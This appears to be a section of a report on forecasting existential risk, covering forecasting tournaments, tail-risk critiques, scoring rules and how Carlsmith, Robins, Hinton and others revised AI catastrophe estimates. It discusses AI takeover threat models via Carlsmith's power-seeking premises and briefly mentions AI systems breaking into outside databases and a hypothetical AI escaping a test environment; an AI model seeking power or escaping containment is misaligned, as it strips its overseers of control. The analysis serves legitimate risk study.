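*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports a much longer test. It scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Forecasters counted as experts on a subject if they had specialised in it.

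Tetlock and his co-authors wanted to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so they picked outcomes that change slowly but not too rarely. Their version of the Brier score gives values half as large as the version used earlier, so answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
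| Nuclear status: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: no-change rule | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: no-change rule | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other well-educated forecasters, even 25 years ahead. Over that period, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters. Experts on borders had no advantage. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear status, and Tetlock and colleagues project that soon after the fifty-year mark, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% every time.

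The difference may exist because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has an equally good theory of secession. If so, long-range forecasts of extinction should be better for dangers whose mechanism scientists understand, such as asteroids, than for those that depend on future politics or technology. But the proliferation result is limited evidence, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the experts had about a minute to judge each country. They may have been skilled forecasters, or they may just have been right about three countries they followed closely.

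The study also came close to existential risk. In 1997 it included the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Average forecast of nuclear use | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The experts' average estimates for ten years and a hundred years are unusually consistent with each other. If the risk is constant, 5% over ten years implies 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% over a hundred, which is what they said. The others' average of 13% over ten years implies 75% over a hundred, but they said 42%. Most people underestimate how quickly a small risk adds up, so a person who gives a low risk of extinction per century may hold a yearly estimate that implies a much higher risk per century.

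The experts got better scores because nobody used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2022. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no use in those 25 years, so the outcome is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If a nuclear war had begun before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Tetlock and his co-authors point out that experts must score worse whenever they give a lower probability than others to a catastrophe that then occurs.

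The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over 50 and 100 years, so the experts' better record doesn't help us choose between their estimates for these longer periods either.

### Yes-or-no questions and extreme events

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks such tournaments reveal nothing about catastrophes. In 2022 he and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that passed off skill at sports-like contests as skill at assessing extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to assess extreme risks. American intelligence agencies had paid for better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

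Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also conceded that nobody had tested whether superforecasters' methods work on very rare events. They expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but they don't know how quickly.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the objection mathematically. Let P(x) be the probability that a disaster kills more than x people. A tournament might ask for P(K), the probability of passing some threshold K, such as a million deaths. Someone preparing for disasters needs to know the expected loss from all disasters above K, which is

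expected loss = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards

The first term counts K deaths for each disaster above the threshold, and the second adds any deaths beyond K. A tournament that scores only P(K) gives forecasters no reason to get the second term right.

The size of the second term depends on how slowly P(x) falls as disasters get bigger. In many models of wars and pandemics, P(x) follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to x^−α for some number α. The smaller α is, the "fatter" the tail and the more likely the largest disasters are. In the following example, three forecasters all give a 1% chance of a disaster that kills more than a million people and differ only about α. The death toll can't exceed a world population of 8 billion.

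| α | Chance of more than a million deaths | Expected deaths | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 20,000 | 1 in 6.4 billion |
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.8 million | 1 in 9,000 |

All three would get the same score on the million-death question, but their expected losses differ by a factor of 90 and their probabilities of extinction by a factor of about 700,000. Taleb and colleagues estimate that α is well below 1 for both wars and pandemics, the range where the choice of threshold matters most.

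Half of this objection doesn't apply to extinction itself. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so the size of the loss is fixed and a probability is the right thing to ask for. But the other half becomes more serious, because inferring skill at forecasting extinction from skill at forecasting smaller disasters requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution.

Taleb recommends studying the whole distribution of losses and taking precautions, without relying on point forecasts. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answer that precaution needs probabilities too. People have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, and governments can't spend heavily against every danger someone can describe. Deciding which stories to ignore means judging some too improbable, even if no one states a probability.

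One illustration uses alarms to separate skill from caution. To catch 84% of real threats, superforecasters would also raise false alarms for about half of the harmless ones, and ordinary forecasters for about two-thirds. Better forecasting reduces the number of false alarms, but policymakers still have to decide how many to tolerate. These rates come from questions of middling probability, so they can't settle whether superforecasters have the same advantage in forecasting extinction.

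The two sides disagree about usefulness partly because they use different examples. Taleb and his co-authors ask what anyone would do differently if the chance of conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what an American president would have done if intelligence briefings in late 2019 had raised his probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. A tenfold increase could justify a different policy even if the final estimate was rough, but an increase of two percentage points rarely would.

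### Extrapolating from smaller harms

Extrapolation uses the frequency of smaller disasters to estimate the risk of larger ones, rather than relying on forecasters' judgement. Terrorism has enough cases to try it. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013), Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard fitted statistical models to about 13,000 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to find out how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. The models fitted the larger attacks reasonably well.

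Nothing in the mathematics stops anyone from extending such a curve to the whole of humanity. About 1,000 of the attacks killed ten people or more. If the number of attacks that kill at least x people falls as x^−1.3, the expected number that kill 8 billion is

1,000 × (10 / 8,000,000,000)^1.3 ≈ 3 in a billion

over a period as long as the one in the data. An exponent of 1.4 fits about as well and lowers the answer to 3 in 10 billion.

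The larger problem is that the exponent could be 1.3 up to 3,000 deaths and different above that. The deadliest attack in the data killed fewer than 3,000 people, but the calculation extrapolates to a death toll more than two million times as large.

| Exponent above 3,000 deaths | Extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3 in 100 billion |
| 1.3 (no bend) | 3 in a billion |
| 1.0 | 1 in 4 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,700 |

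A bend from 1.3 to 1.0 would be hard to see on a graph, but it multiplies the risk by about 85. The data can't rule out any of these rows, because there are no attacks in the range where the rows differ. Even a perfect fit to the smaller attacks would therefore leave the extinction risk uncertain by a factor of ten million.

The curve could bend in either direction. Bombs and guns can't kill billions of people however many terrorists use them, so the curve for ordinary attacks must eventually fall more steeply. An engineered pandemic could spread by itself, so it might belong on a different curve. Someone who knew which weapons will exist in 2060 could choose between the rows, but the estimate would then come almost entirely from that knowledge, not from the 13,000 attacks.

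AI has a much shorter record of deadly accidents and attacks than terrorism, so forecasters have to estimate for themselves how likely losses of each size are. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (2026) does this for a series of increasingly large losses. Researchers can check such forecasts of the smaller losses against events within a few years, which they can't do with a forecast of extinction alone.

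Graded forecasts also expose contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 100 people, 3% for 10,000 and 1% for a million. Her probability falls by a factor of about three with each hundredfold increase in deaths, so the same pattern would give about 0.1% for all 8 billion people. If she says 5% for extinction, she contradicts herself, because a disaster that kills everyone also kills a million. If she says 0.5%, she is consistent but must think that a very large AI disaster is more likely to kill everyone than the pattern suggests. She might have a good reason, for example that an AI system able to kill a billion people could probably also prevent the survivors from stopping it. Even a good record on the lower levels wouldn't test that reason.

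### Scoring forecasts without outcomes

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, which rewards participants for predicting other people's forecasts. In the version that Karger and colleagues recommend, organisers divide accurate forecasters into two separate teams, and each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between her answer and the other team's median. If that median is 3%, an answer of 2% is off by one percentage point and an answer of 6% is off by three, so the 6% answer gets nine times the penalty. Forecasters learn their scores within days instead of waiting decades for the outcome.

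The hope is that the best way to predict what careful forecasters will say is to work out the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this with Schelling points, which are answers that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose them. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

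Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on an answer that took little work. Karger and his co-authors imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. The first two outcomes disappear if Anna always does the serious modelling, the others know that someone does, the prize is worth the effort and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same number.

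That last assumption is doubtful for extinction. The tournament's experts and superforecasters still gave very different estimates after four months of work. Also, if both teams have read that 5% is a common answer among published estimates, they can agree on it without doing any modelling.

The evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from questions that forecasters had some means of answering. Karger and his co-authors randomly assigned forecasters to be rewarded for predicting one another's forecasts, to be rewarded for accuracy, or to a control group with neither incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. In a second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Ordinary scoring was impossible because no one could observe how many people would have died under a policy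 that the government didn't adopt. The forecasters converged on a ranking that Karger and his co-authors think holds up well in hindsight.

Neither study could test whether the method works when the whole group shares a mistake. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1% but expects the other team's median to be 3% does best by answering 3%. Choosing teams with strong records should make her less likely to expect a biased answer, but records on short-run questions don't show who is unbiased about extinction. In their later report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call measures based on such agreement a "silver standard" and recommend trusting them only where they also help predict events that can be checked.

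A forecaster may also hold back information that she thinks the other team lacks. Karger and his co-authors propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a relevant article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for facts that anyone might look up, but less well for an unusual argument that most of the other team would read and reject.

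The economist Dražen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) offers a way to reward people for stating their own opinion even if they expect to be in a minority. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. In its simplest form, the score is

ln(actual share who gave her answer / average predicted share) + Σ actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)

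where the average is a geometric mean and the sum runs over all the possible answers. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second part is a penalty for predicting the shares badly, and it is zero for a perfect prediction.

Suppose 100 forecasters are asked whether the risk of extinction this century is above 1%. Every one of them predicts that 20 will say yes and 80 will say no, but 30 say yes and 70 say no.

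| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% | ln(0.30/0.20) = +0.41 | −0.03 | +0.38 |
| No | 70% | 80% | ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.16 |

The minority answer wins because more people gave it than the group predicted. The method rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Someone who believes the risk is above 1% has reason to expect that belief to be more common than someone who rejects it would. She should therefore think that the average prediction underestimates how many people share her answer. Prelec proved that answering honestly is a person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and everyone began with the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed. According to Karger and his co-authors, a 2017 study by Frank and others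 found that the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

The truth serum removes the reason to answer 3% while believing 0.1%, but it doesn't make the belief more accurate. In the example, the 30 people who said yes would get the same scores whether the true risk was 50% or one in a billion. Their answer might have been surprisingly common because they knew something the others didn't, or because the others had underestimated how far a mistaken idea had spread.

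### When a forecast of opinion looks like a probability

Readers may mistake predictions of opinions for predictions of events. This happened with a question in LEAP, a monthly panel of AI experts, about whether AI progress by the end of 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the organisers had reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios.

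The commenter said that the scenarios were only the best match among three descriptions, so an answer for "rapid" was not the probability that everything in the rapid scenario would come true. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed to correct this in a later version of its report. The commenter also argued, with less confidence, that a predicted share of panellists is not a probability at all.

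The wording of the question supports the second point. One panellist might be certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 30%, but the first is sure that "rapid" won't win a majority, while the second thinks there is a 30% chance that it will.

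The answer can also differ from the panellist's own probability if she expects the panel to make mistakes. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her predicted share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%, almost three times her own probability. When an event is unlikely, even a small rate of mistaken "rapid" answers can account for most of the predicted share.

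Asking for both numbers would easily avoid the problem. A panellist would first give her own probability of rapid progress, then predict how the panel will vote in 2030. Her prediction could then be scored against the vote. For extinction, there would still be no outcome to check her own probability against, but nobody would mistake her prediction of the vote for that probability.

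## Published personal estimates and how their authors revised them

Surveys and tournaments collect many estimates but little of the reasoning behind them. A few people have published a personal estimate with their reasons and later given a different number. Their accounts sometimes show what changed: the evidence, the way they combined it, the weight they gave other people's opinions, or the event they were estimating.

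### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He divided the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

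| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
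| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the premise about difficulty, partly because he expected testing to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. He also gave 40% to the loss of all human power, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and could fall far short of that outcome. He would have added one or two percentage points to the total for scenarios that don't fit the premises.

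He called the result "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Few people who publish an estimate of existential risk report how much it varies.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He gave no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed. Small changes would have been enough, since leaving the first premise at 65% and raising each of the others by ten points, with a cap of 100%, gives a product of 11%.

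In a later essay, Carlsmith explained why the 5% had bothered him. He had given such systems a 65% chance of existing by 2070, so 5% overall implied that humanity had about a 92% chance of avoiding this catastrophe if they did exist. When he imagined facing a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than those odds implied.

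On this account, Carlsmith changed his estimate mainly because he noticed that his old numbers implied something he didn't believe, not because he had new evidence or a new model. He isn't sure whether he also learned enough in the meantime to justify doubling the estimate, and allows that he may have been wrong in 2021. In his essay, he mainly argues that people should anticipate such changes of mind.

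It isn't clear whether imagined fear should count for so much. Carlsmith raises the case of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane but has no reason to raise her estimate now. He trusts his own future self more than hers because his will have seen more. A commenter on the essay objected that the future self sends no information back, so anything the exercise produces comes from the present Carlsmith. The exercise can still expose an inconsistency, as it did with the 92%, but it can't determine whether he should raise the total or lower the 65%.

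The new figure was also only just above the range over which his estimate already varied with his mood. From the two numbers alone, a reader couldn't have ruled out that he was simply more anxious when he answered in 2022 than in 2021.

### How fragile the product is

The forecaster Eli Lifland assigned the same six premises probabilities of 80, 85, 75, 90, 80 and 95%. Their product is about 35%, nearly seven times Carlsmith's. No single input looks extreme, and both men give the last premise 95%. They differ most on how hard it is to build systems that won't seek power (75% for Lifland, 40% for Carlsmith) and on whether the damage would grow into a complete loss of human power (80% against 40%). Together, these two differences raise the total by a factor of 3.75.

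Splitting an estimate into parts helps people find where they disagree, which they can't learn by comparing totals such as 5% and 35%. Carlsmith and Lifland could see that they should spend their time on alignment and on society's ability to recover, and could leave incentives aside.

The disadvantage is that modest errors in the inputs compound. The table shows how each product changes if every input moves ten percentage points in the same direction, with a cap of 100%.

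| Inputs | Ten points lower | As given | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 1.6% | 5.1% | 13% |
| Lifland | 16% | 35% | 65% |

People who give round numbers can easily be off by five points, and ten is not a large error for a judgement such as "75%". Lowering or raising every step by ten points moves Lifland's total to about one in six or about two in three. Carlsmith's total varies less in percentage points but more as a ratio, by a factor of eight compared with Lifland's four, because ten points is a bigger share of 40% than of 90%.

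Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but a gloomy mood, or a general belief that institutions respond badly to danger, would probably raise several inputs together. Breaking the question into six parts doesn't protect against such errors, because the same person answers all six.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

Some critics think that estimates like Carlsmith's, which multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps, are biased downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, calls this mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". A well-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Carlsmith discusses this criticism in his report and accepts much of it.

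People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each 50% and get 12.5%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

If one step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the next step should get a probability of 82% and the last 89%. Carlsmith did estimate conditional probabilities like these. But it is hard to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite earlier warnings, and someone who pictures it only vaguely will underestimate what could follow.

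The number of premises can also affect the estimate. Many people are reluctant to go above 95%, so they could give twenty practically certain premises a combined probability of only 36%. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote his six-premise argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't put much weight on the result because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

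Finally, a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. Researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or a system that doesn't fit Carlsmith's description might seek power anyway. He therefore regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, provided the individual probabilities are right.

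A single overall guess is not necessarily better. Carlsmith points out that some events do require many things to happen, and a short argument can hide them. The method can also be used to argue for pessimism, by listing six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If each has an 80% chance, multiplying them gives a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of catastrophe. Ignoring connections between the steps, or other routes to survival, would then overstate the risk, because these omissions lower the estimate for whichever outcome the author breaks into steps.

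### Selected arguments and imperfect concepts

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, is more worried about estimates that are too high than too low, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He agrees that breaking a catastrophe into a detailed chain of steps tends to give lower estimates. He thinks this may be because the method is biased or because the catastrophe really does depend on several separate steps.

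Sempere also thinks the available arguments are one-sided. A small, capable community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and he thinks nobody has put comparable effort into the case against. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else, so the best version of their objection never gets written. A newcomer who weighs the existing arguments fairly could therefore end up too worried. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own judgment, because the people he talks to most about the risk are friends and colleagues who are "heavily selected" for concern.

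An imbalance of this kind makes winning most of the arguments weaker evidence than it seems to the winner. The imbalance doesn't show which side is right, since defenders of evolution have also written long lists of replies to creationists, and they are correct.

Sempere also worries about the concepts in the chain. Many of the classic arguments predate modern machine learning, and he isn't sure which of them apply to the systems companies now build. Each step can look sound while a vague term hides a problem. He compares this with the argument that a tax on land value distorts no economic decisions, because nobody can change the amount of land. The argument persuades many people, but a government first has to measure the land's value, and doing so might introduce distortion.

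He suggests estimating the chance that the model is sound. Suppose a chain gives 35%, its concepts have a 60% chance of being sound, and the risk would be 5% if they aren't. The overall estimate is then 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 5% = 23%. The 60% and 5% are also judgements, and probably harder to make than those in the chain.

Despite his scepticism, Sempere puts the chance of catastrophe at around 10%. He puts the chance that advanced power-seeking systems become feasible by 2070 at around 40%. If both figures cover the same period and the whole risk comes from such systems, they imply a 25% chance of catastrophe once such systems are feasible, about three times what Carlsmith's original figures implied.

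### Robins's discount for other people's views

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2025) took eleven claims from Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk. Each claim, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", would give some reason not to expect a catastrophe. Robins gave, for example, a 15% chance that general AI won't arrive by 2040 and a 20% chance that people would identify and stop a misaligned system in time. He admitted that his figure of 80% for the chance that solving alignment would lead to a good future was "based on nothing but vibes".

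Together the claims gave a probability of catastrophe of about 37.5%. This seemed far too high to Robins, so he reduced it because earlier predictions of the end of the world had all failed, superforecasters gave much lower numbers, and the AI developers and officials who knew most seemed unconcerned. The original title gave the final figure as 2.76%, but his follow-up a year later gives it as 3.38%.

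By August 2026, Robins had raised the result of the chain in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* to 42.2%. He had become more confident in rapid AI progress and less confident that intelligence leads to good behaviour, after AI systems broke into outside databases. He had also become more optimistic that people could stop a misaligned system, giving them a 30% chance, because the dangers were appearing gradually and companies and governments were reacting.

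He changed the discount much more. He no longer counted failed prophecies, since most came from people with no expertise in the technology they feared, and he called his earlier trust in insiders naive. The only discount he kept was for superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. He gave them a weight of 60% and himself 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Applying each year's discount to each year's chain shows which change mattered most. In the table, applying the 2025 discount means dividing the odds by 17, because that is the factor that lowered 37.5% to 3.38%.

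| Result of the chain | With the 2025 discount | With the 2026 discount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: 37.5% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 2026: 42.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |

A year of news about the eleven claims would have raised the estimate by less than one percentage point if Robins had kept his old discount. The new discount alone would have raised it by twelve points, and it accounts for about nine-tenths of the revision in log-odds.

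Evidence and method are not fully separate here, because events also influenced the discount. Since Robins's first post, AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely, and several leading developers had publicly warned of extinction. These events mostly changed whom he trusted, though, rather than his view of the danger itself.

Robins says the 60% weight he gave the superforecasters is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging log-odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%. With ordinary averaging, his own view supplies 16.9 of the 17.4 percentage points. The weight on the superforecasters therefore lowered his estimate substantially, but the result would barely have changed if they had said one in a million. The choice between two reasonable ways of averaging affected the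 result far more than a year of developments in AI did, so the two decimal places in "17.42%" are hard to take seriously. Robins describes his error bars as wide.

### Hinton's public figures

Geoffrey Hinton gives his estimates in interviews and has not published a calculation. The outcome and the period they cover change from one interview to the next.

| Date | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
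| 2023 | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | Not given |
| 9 September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | A decade |
| After 16 September 2026 | 10–20% | Catastrophic harm | Not given |
| Reported 15 October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | The next few decades |

The 2023 figure comes from a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), which also says that Hinton raised it a year later. In early September, he said on the BBC programme *Newsnight* that 10% was not unreasonable but that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. According to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026), the presenter had asked him whether the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years was above 10%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* first reports that he called a risk of more than 10% not unreasonable, but in the remarks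 it then quotes, he endorses only 10%.

The presenter had already mentioned that number to Hinton, so it may have anchored his answer. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because he had given about the same figure three years earlier.

He also told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. He can believe this without knowing how to estimate the risk, if he thinks the evidence rules out very low numbers but doesn't single out any higher one. But his reason was that humanity has never created anything smarter than itself, and a lack of precedent can't rule out 1% by itself. He would also need to argue that such systems could come to want to get rid of people and would be able to do it.

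Hinton's estimate may imply a higher yearly risk than before, even where the number stayed the same. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that in the same interview he said he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer. A 10% risk spread evenly over 40 years is about 0.26% a year, while over ten years it is about 1.05%, four times as much. But Hinton has not presented his figures as yearly rates, and he may simply expect the same danger to arrive sooner.

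The two later figures are equally hard to compare. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophic harm, so it should usually get a lower probability, yet Hinton gave 10–20% for both. The most likely explanation is that he didn't calculate either figure. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that he called his figure a "gut feeling". Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that it was based on neither science nor research. In the *Guardian* interview that 凤凰网 describes, Hinton answered that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction. He added that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

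Harford observes that people make predictions for many purposes besides accuracy, including to get attention. Hinton says he means his number as a warning. Treating it as a measurement, and a change from 10% to 10–20% as new information about the risk, would assume more precision than he claims.

### Who publishes a revision

These cases can't show how people usually revise their estimates, because there are only a few of them and people who write about a revision are unlikely to be typical. Someone whose estimate hasn't changed has less reason to write a second post, and someone whose estimate has fallen may have lost interest in the subject. Carlsmith, Robins and Hinton all raised their estimates, but that is poor evidence of a general trend, however good their reasons were.

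The explanations also come from the people who revised their estimates, usually after the fact. The arithmetic in Robins's posts shows which step raised his number, but not why he changed that step. In 2025 he looked for reasons to lower the result after 37.5% seemed too high to him. He might have judged the same three reasons differently if the calculation had produced 3%. Carlsmith did the reverse, raising a total after he found its implications too reassuring. Both let an intuition about the answer overrule the explicit calculation, so the calculations only partly reflect what they believed.

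An author could make a later revision easier to check by publishing the inputs to the estimate, the rule for combining them with other people's views, and the events that would change each input. A reader could then apply the old rule to the new evidence and see how much of the revision remained unexplained. Robins published enough for a reader to try this roughly. Carlsmith published the inputs to his first estimate but not to his second, and Hinton has published no inputs for any of his figures.

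## What probability theory requires of revision

Probability theory restricts how someone may revise an estimate of a risk, but it doesn't settle how large the risk is. The restrictions apply to any starting number, so people who start at 0.1% and at 50% can both use them to check their revisions.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

In odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

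The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability if no catastrophe is coming. Someone who puts the risk at 5% has odds of 1:19. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies her odds by 3, to 3:19, which raises her probability to 3/22, or 13.6%. The same evidence would move someone at 0.1% to 0.3%, and someone at 50% to 75%.

The factor of three is hard to judge. A doctor can work out the likelihood ratio of a blood test by giving it to people with and without the disease, but nobody can compare civilisations that died out with ones that survived. Suppose an AI system escapes from a test environment. If a person thinks this had a 90% chance of happening in a world where AI will destroy humanity and a 30% chance in a world where it won't, the ratio is three. If she thinks companies test so carelessly that the second figure should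 be 80%, the ratio is only about 1.1, and her estimate rises from 5% to 5.6%. She can't choose between 30% and 80% by considering how frightening the escape was.

Combining several pieces of evidence is harder because she can multiply the ratios only if the pieces are independent, as with the tournament's four AI results. Three escapes with a ratio of three each would take her from 5% to 59% if they were independent, but if one badly designed test caused all three, she should stay near 14%.

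People also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, according to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), which combined a controlled experiment with data from betting and financial markets. Most news about extinction is presumably weak evidence, so if the pattern carries over, people's estimates will move too much with each story and too little when something decisive happens.

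### Today's estimate as an average of later ones

Before any evidence arrives, a person can work out what she would believe with it and without it. Let C be the catastrophe and E the evidence. Since C must occur either with E or without it,

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

If she revises by Bayes' rule, the two conditional probabilities are the estimates she will hold once she knows whether E happened. Today's estimate is therefore the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, a result called the martingale property.

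Suppose a piece of evidence has a 30% chance of appearing next year if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. If someone thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance of coming, she should give the evidence an overall chance of 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11%. If it appears, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 13.6%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 3.9%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each (0.11 × 13.6% + 0.89 × 3.9%), is the 5% she started with.

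The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule, the reflection principle, in 1984. It requires a person's probability for a claim, on the supposition that she will later give it probability x, to be x now. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the martingale property. The principle makes sense only if she trusts her later self, as someone who will know everything she knows now and more.

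Someone who puts the risk at 5% today but gives an even chance to putting it at 20% or more next year has incoherent beliefs. Even if all her other possible estimates for next year were zero, the average would be at least 0.5 × 20% = 10%. She has to raise today's estimate to at least 10%, cut the chance of reaching 20% to at most 25%, or do some of each.

The chance that an estimate will rise x-fold, whether by a given date or at any time in the future, can't exceed 1/x. If a forecaster stops revising as soon as her estimate reaches x times today's value, the average of her possible final estimates still equals today's estimate, so the chance that she stops there is at most 1/x.

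Carlsmith uses the limit to question people who dismiss AI risk but might easily come to worry about it. He takes a figure of 1 in 5 million from the philosopher David Thorstad, who has since called it too generous. An estimate of 1% is 50,000 times higher, so anyone who holds Thorstad's figure should give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

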